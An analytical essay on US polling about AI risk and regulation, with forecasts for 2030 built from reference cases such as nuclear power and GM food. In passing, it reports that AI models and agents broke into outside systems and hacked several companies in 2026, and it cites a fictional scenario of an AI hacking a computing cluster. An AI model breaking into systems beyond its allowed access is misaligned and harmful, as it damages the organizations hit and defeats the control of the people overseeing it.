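| Navigator, October | There should be more regulation of AI | 66% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too quickly | 64% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 30% |

The last figure is low partly because respondents had four options, and another 47% chose slowing down. The Navigator figure comes from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

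Support for rules seems to be growing slowly. Navigator's figure was six points higher than in December 2025. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who said the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Annenberg's figure rose two to three points in four months, which could be chance.

Support for regulation also varies much less between groups than concern does. In Annenberg's polling, frequent AI users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect a negative effect, but only 8 points less likely to say the government had done too little (63% against 71%). In Navigator's poll, 57% of people who said they loved AI wanted more regulation of it. The parties differ more, but majorities of both said in Annenberg's summer survey that the government had done too little (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans), even though Republicans' concern about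 AI has been falling.

Pollsters rarely mention the drawbacks of rules in such questions. Quinnipiac did say that safety standards might slow AI down, and its question still got the highest support of all, but slowing AI down is a benefit to the 64% of Americans who think it is developing too quickly. A harder and fairer test would mention a possible loss of something people want, such as a year's delay in new medical treatments. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. The phrase "independent safety standards" may also raise support, because it is attractive and few people like to tell an interviewer that they oppose safety.

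Support for a rule drops when the rule is drastic and specific. A poll discussed by The Argument in June 2026 found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most contact with AI.

People are also much more certain that they want rules for AI than about who should make them. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents had no opinion on whether the government had done too much or too little, but when Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% were unsure. When Navigator let people pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, the most popular option, 33% chose a new federal agency, and 17% trusted none of the options. Many Americans seem to want AI controlled without having a view about any particular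 law.

Opinion has moved fastest on local data centres. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of Americans opposed to new ones in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. Opposition rose by about as much among the people Annenberg interviewed twice, so a difference between the two samples can't explain the rise. Voters may notice a building site and a higher electricity bill more than a debate about testing standards.

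### Is AI becoming an important issue?

Until recently AI mattered little to people compared with other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. The paper concludes that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilize the public, and that campaigners would do better to talk about jobs and children.

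In the United States this has started to change. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. No other issue that Navigator tested grew as much that year, and by October people chose AI as often as crime and taxes. It was still far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

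In September, Americans still rarely named AI when Gallup asked for the country's main problem, though a fifth now choose it in Navigator's poll. The two results are compatible because Navigator shows people a list and lets them choose five issues, while Gallup's respondents have to think of one.

About two-thirds of the increase in Navigator's figure came after August, when companies were disclosing that their models had broken into outside systems. In June, Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument had worried that only a crisis would make AI a more important issue to the public. The timing suggests that a series of focusing events without mass casualties may have been enough. But the incidents may not explain the whole increase, because an election campaign was also under way and executives and politicians were arguing publicly about whether to slow AI down.

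General opinion of AI barely changed over the same months. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% of Americans in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good. The summer's news seems to have made the issue more important to people without turning many more of them against AI.

It is too early to know whether the attention will last. Navigator's last reading is from early October, and the latest of the five surveys in Roser's November comparison ended on 13 October, three weeks before the midterm elections.

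## Forecasting support for AI safety measures

When concern about AI jumped in 2023, several people predicted what the public would do next. We can now check some of their forecasts against what happened.

### How the forecasts of 2023 have done

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, worried that campaigners had won the public's attention too soon. He thought AI capable of causing human extinction was probably more than ten years away. He suggested that by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look a bit silly. Campaigners would then struggle to get people to listen just as the real danger approached.

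Matthew Barnett, then at the AI forecasting organization Epoch, expected nearly the opposite. He thought governments would adopt stricter rules as AI systems became more powerful and more people feared losing control of them. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that by 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models.

Public concern about AI was as common in 2026 as in 2023. In Pew's polls, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both years. One commenter in an online discussion in 2023 had suggested that the concern might last only about a year before people dismissed AI as a stale problem.

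Ó hÉigeartaigh's date has not arrived, but so far the warnings about AI do not look foolish. He had accepted as plausible or even likely the objection that AI would keep doing such impressive things that nobody would think them foolish. He was more accurate about politicians. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on AI safety that President Biden had signed in 2023, although public concern had hardly changed.

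Barnett's record is mixed. He criticized a fictional scenario in which an AI system hacks a large computing cluster and the public forgets about it as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. In 2026 AI agents hacked several companies, and the share of Americans who wanted politicians to focus on AI nearly doubled between August and October. But AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026 while Pew's measure of concern stayed flat, so concern doesn't simply rise with capability. In late 2026 Congress was still debating bills on testing advanced models.

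These forecasts are hard to score because none is tied to a specific poll question, and none makes clear whether it is about concern, salience or support for rules.

### Why a simple decay curve failed

The simplest way to forecast fading concern is to assume that it falls by the same proportion every year. In 2025, the Bentley-Gallup polls would have encouraged such a forecast, since the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had dropped from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) described Americans as "increasingly neutral" about AI's impact.

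If concern keeps a fraction r of its level each year, then:

40 × r² = 31, so r ≈ 0.88

Another year at that rate gives 31 × 0.88, or about 27%, for 2026. The poll found 39%.

The forecaster might object that this is the wrong curve, because the entire nine-point fall happened in the first year and concern then stayed at 31% (Gallup, *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The table shows what three curves would have predicted.

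| Assumption | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Concern keeps falling at the average rate of 2023–25 | 27% |
| Concern falls every year as fast as it did in 2023–24 | 19% |
| Concern has already levelled off | 31% |
| Actual result | 39% |

Even the best of the three missed by eight points. Each survey covered more than 3,000 adults, so chance can't explain the error.

The curves fail because they assume that nothing new will worry people. That assumption was reasonable for flood insurance, because Gallagher could measure how a community behaved in the dry years after a flood. AI has not had any dry years. A more realistic formula adds the new concern that arises each year, s:

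concern next year = r × concern this year + s

If people lose 22.5% of their concern each year, as they did in 2023–24, then events must have added about 7 points of new concern in 2025 and 15 in 2026. Nine points a year would hold concern at 40%. The formula can fit any series of polls if the forecaster chooses s, the new concern added each year, after seeing the results, so it explains why the earlier forecast failed but doesn't give a better one. It also shows that people can get used to each piece of news about AI without total concern ever falling.

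The national trend also doesn't show that concern fell and rose in somewhat different age groups. Most of the drop in 2024 came from Americans over 30. The rise in 2026 was largest among adults under 30, among whom Gallup recorded an increase from 36% to 47% in one year.

Trust in businesses has held up better. The share of Americans who trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and fell only to 27% in 2026, so some of the early softening in public attitudes has lasted.

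### What nine earlier cases suggest

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and count how often the outcome they care about occurred. This gives a base rate, which they adjust for whatever is unusual about the new case.

The next table lists the cases with figures for at least two dates. Each row starts from the first peak in concern, or from the first good poll, because a forecaster at the time could not have known whether a higher peak would follow. Concern about AI first peaked in 2023.

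| Case | Concern at the start | About ten years later | Support for rules by then | Benefit people could see | Focusing events | Did the technology keep changing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF, Australia | 31% did not approve (1982) | About 25% (average, 1982–97) | No poll | Babies | Reports of discarded embryos | Slowly |
| Kidney transplants, Britain | Operations fell by about a quarter (late 1980) | Above the old level by 1982 | No poll | Patients saved | *Panorama* programme | Slowly |
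| Heart transplants, Japan | Operations stopped (1968) | Still none | No poll | None inside Japan | Wada case | Yes, abroad |
| Nuclear power, US | 43% opposed new plants (1979) | 76% (1990) | 66% wanted stricter rules (1986) | Electricity, but other plants supplied it too | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | Slowly |
| Nuclear war, US | 76% expected a world war (early 1950s) | 19% (1959), 53% (1961) | 77% wanted to keep a halt in testing (1959) | None | Korean War, Berlin crisis | Yes |
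| Genetic engineering, US | 52% thought serious danger likely (1986) | 60% (about 1993) | 77% (1986, a decade after the first alarm) | Medicines | None that caused harm | Yes |
| GM food, EU | 61% did not want it encouraged (1999) | 72% (2010) | No poll | Little | "Mad cow" crisis | Slowly |
| GM food, US | 21% thought GM crops very dangerous to the environment (2000) | 25% (2010) | Broad support for labels (2000) | Little | None | Slowly |
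| Human cloning, US | 88% called it wrong (2001) | 88% (2010) | No poll | None | Dolly the sheep | Nobody is known to have cloned a human |

Concern was clearly lower about ten years later in three of the nine cases (IVF, British transplants and nuclear war), a base rate of 33%. Only three cases have a figure for support for rules, and it was above 60% in all of them.

The 33% figure is unreliable because it comes from only nine cases, and small changes to the list alter it a great deal. Even if the nine were a random sample of feared technologies, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 70%.

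| Version of the reference class | Concern faded | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All nine cases | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| Without IVF | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Without IVF, nuclear power and nuclear war | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Genetic engineering, GM food and cloning counted as one case | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| All nine plus railways, recorded music, radio and comic books | 7 of 13 | 54% |

The genetic cases could reasonably be counted as one, since many people disliked all of them as interference with nature. The last row assumes that the popular histories are accurate. Nobody polled the public about railway sickness, so those four cases rest on anecdotes. But without them, the table would rely on long series of polls and contain too many lasting fears, because pollsters tend to drop technologies that people have stopped arguing about. A columnist's list of funny old panics would contain too many fears that faded.

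Ten years is also an arbitrary interval. American opposition to new nuclear plants was much higher 11 years after Three Mile Island, yet support for nuclear power is near a record high today. Fear of war was three-quarters below its starting level in 1959, but less than a third below it in 1961.

The table suggests that the chance of a clear fall in concern within a decade is between one in six and one in two. That is enough to reject the claim that concern nearly always fades, but forecasting concern about AI also requires looking at AI itself.

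### How AI differs from the earlier cases

No earlier case combines visible benefits, repeated focusing events and a technology that changes every few months. IVF had visible benefits, nuclear power had repeated accidents, and nuclear weapons became steadily more powerful.

Many Americans worry about AI even though most now use language models, and use should reduce concern if anything does. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Most users reported good experiences, such as learning something new. In the same survey, 69% thought AI would weaken bonds between people, and 64% thought it would undermine their sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. Unlike train passengers, who did not find that they had even a mild form of railway sickness, AI users have found new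 things to worry about. About half said they at least sometimes felt lazy when using a chatbot, and 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on one.

Job losses could make concern about AI last, because people who lose work to AI experience the harm directly, whereas most of the earlier fears were about harms that might never happen. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year before but far below the 79% who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Some of that wider fear may prove exaggerated and fade if unemployment caused by AI stays low, but if it rises, many of the other 73% of workers could start to worry.

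The effect of AI's growing capability on public concern is less predictable. Each new model can make people's reassuring experience with earlier models out of date, which should keep concern from fading. But Americans largely lost interest in nuclear weapons after 1963, even as the weapons became more destructive. People are more likely to notice changes in a tool they use at work than changes in missiles kept in silos, so growing capability will probably do more to sustain concern about AI than it did to sustain concern about nuclear weapons.

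Fears about AI are also unusually varied. In a 2026 survey of 15 countries, people most often feared job losses, loss of human control and misuse by criminals or other bad actors (GZERO Media, 2026). Good news about one of these fears doesn't settle the others, so a complete return to calm is less likely.

### What the calls for a slowdown signal

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training, though he still opposed a general pause.

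Nuclear companies in the 1970s told the public that serious accidents were extremely unlikely. AI companies are telling the public the opposite, which gives people less reason to assume that critics are ignorant or hostile to technology. The companies' position also agrees with what most Americans want, which, according to CBS News, is to slow AI development but not stop it.

AI executives' support for safety rules may not last. Many biologists in the 1970s soon turned against the rules on genetic engineering that they had asked for. AI executives have far more money at stake, and could change their minds if a competitor moved ahead. But public demand for strict rules on genetic engineering was still high a decade after most biologists had become less worried, so public support for AI rules might survive a similar change among executives.

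Opposition to a slowdown comes partly from the White House. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. If Republican voters come to see AI rules as a Democratic cause, cultural cognition theory predicts that their support will fall even if the technology becomes more dangerous.

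The parties have not yet divided so clearly on AI. In a September New York Times/Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). AP-NORC found a similarly small lead for Democrats. Since neither party has a clear lead, both can still try to win voters' trust on the issue.

### What the midterm elections showed

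The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which money from the AI industry played a large part. Super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $250 million on behalf of the cryptocurrency and AI industries. Most of the races they spent on were for safe seats, but nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive ones. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on those nine races and $28.3 million on the three their side won.

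Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, which shows that the industry could not buy competitive seats in a difficult year for its candidates. It doesn't show that voters rejected those candidates because of AI, since Republicans were having a bad year anyway. Democrats won control of Congress, and one poll in September had put Trump's approval at 32%. The figures also combine cryptocurrency money with AI money. This evidence is too weak to support the claim by Public First, which campaigns for AI regulation, that the results were "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

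There is better evidence that AI influenced campaigns locally. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Days before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing their tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

Most voters put other issues ahead of AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran. Respondents could name as many issues as they liked, so the 35% includes people who cared much more about other issues.

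### Forecasts for 2030

The probabilities in the table are the author's judgment. The author started from the base rates above and adjusted them, without a formula, for the ways AI is unusual.

| What polls will show by the end of 2030 | Probability (author's judgment) |
|---|---|
| **Concern:** in Pew's latest poll, under 45% are more concerned than excited | 20–30% |
| **Concern:** 45% to 60% are | 40–50% |
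| **Concern:** over 60% are | 25–35% |
| **Salience:** at least 5% name AI or technology as the country's main problem in at least one Gallup poll | 60–75% |
| **Salience:** an average of at least 5% do so over the whole of 2030 | 35–50% |
| **Support for rules:** at least 65% want independent safety standards, even if these slow AI down | 85–95% |
| **Support for further rules:** most people say the government does too little, if no major federal law has passed | 80–90% |
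| **Support for further rules:** most people say so, if a major federal law is in force | 45–65% |

The chance of a clear fall in concern is a little below the base rate of 33%. Visible benefits make a fall more likely than it was for GM food, but job losses and constant changes make it less likely. Pew's figure has stayed within a narrow range for three years, even as much more powerful models arrived, so a large move in either direction is less likely than the speed of AI progress alone would suggest.

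Salience is the hardest to forecast because it can change quickly. In most months from January to July 2026, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named technology as the country's main problem, according to Gallup (2026). In July, 5% named race relations and 4% named health care, so reaching 5% would put AI among the more commonly named problems. A serious accident or a wave of layoffs could easily raise AI to that level for a month, but keeping it there for a year would be much harder.

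The importance voters place on an issue can fall within months. In June 2022, weeks after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters said gun policy was extremely important to their vote. By October, that share had fallen by 17 points (Gallup, 2022). Congress had passed a gun law in the meantime, so some voters may have felt that the government had responded.

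If attention to AI faded at the same rate, the share of Americans who chose it as a priority would fall from 21% in Navigator's October poll to about 14% or 15% by February 2027. If the recent rise wore off as slowly as the effect of a flood on insurance purchases, the share would still be above 20%. The next few polls should therefore show which pattern attention to AI follows more closely.

Support for a particular rule gets the highest probability because it has been the steadiest of the three. It starts at 86%, so it could lose a fifth of its supporters and still be above 65%. By contrast, the share of people who say the government does too little could fall if a well-known law satisfied them, as the thermostatic model predicts.

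Several results would change these forecasts:

- Two Pew polls in a row below 47% would make a clear fall in concern more likely than not, especially if a panel survey showed that the same people had relaxed after using AI. Two above 57% would do the same for a rise.
- If Navigator's figure for AI stayed above 20% through 2027, without an election or a new incident to explain it, the forecast for lasting salience should go up. A drop below 10% would suggest that the autumn of 2026 was a brief spike.
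- If a majority of Republicans stopped saying that the government had done too little, the forecasts of majority support for rules should go down. In the summer of 2026, 58% of them said so.
- If fewer than half of respondents wanted safety tests that would delay new medical treatments by a year, current support would look much weaker than 86% suggests.

Fear of catastrophe needs to be measured separately, since worry about jobs alone could keep Pew's figure high. The best baseline is a 2023 YouGov survey of 20,810 adults, in which 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. With so many respondents, the margin of error on the combined 46% is less than one point. If fewer than 40% were concerned when asked the same question in 2028, Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning would look much more plausible than it does now.

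### Why majority support may produce no law

Politicians have to care how many people would change their vote over an issue, which can be far fewer than the number who have an opinion on it.

Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, and 680 of them want companies to test AI models before release. Only 20 of the 680 would vote against their representative for opposing a testing law. An industry group threatens to pay for attack ads that would lose the representative 30 votes if he or she supported it. A representative who wants to keep the seat will oppose the law, even though more than two-thirds of the district wants it. If 60 people would change their vote instead of 20, supporting the law would be safer.

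Congress seems to have seen AI as the first kind of issue, at least until recently. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, asked which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% picked AI or data centres, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living. The survey predates the summer's hacking incidents, and a repeat might give a higher figure for AI.

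Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In an October poll that Roser examined, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. If the 17% began to vote on the issue, few people would vote the other way.

The losses in November may also have made the industry's threats less frightening. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that the industry's super PACs also backed winning candidates who would have won anyway. Many members of the new Congress therefore took office with the industry's help.

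The American system also gives opponents several chances to stop a bill. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Congress can override a president's veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Supporters must also agree on the wording, and many voters have no view on the details.

Large majorities have failed to get their way before. The superpowers never adopted the nuclear freeze that most Americans wanted in the 1980s.

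### Why a law may outlast the concern behind it

The obstacles to passing a law also protect it once it exists. Opponents have to assemble the votes for repeal, and few voters will reward a politician for removing a rule they have forgotten about. Europe's main GM rules, for instance, have been in force for 25 years. Americans' attention to gun policy had dropped within months of the 2022 gun law, but the law stayed in force without it.

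Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it, as biotechnology firms did in Massachusetts. AI companies could also defend a federal testing law, especially if the alternative were different rules in every state.

How long a rule lasts depends on its legal form. Biden's executive order on AI lasted only 15 months, because a new president could cancel it with a signature. A law can also lose its effect if the body that enforces it is neglected, as Cambridge's committee was. Supporters of AI safety measures who expect attention to fade therefore have reason to prefer a law to an executive order, and to seek steady funding for whoever enforces it.
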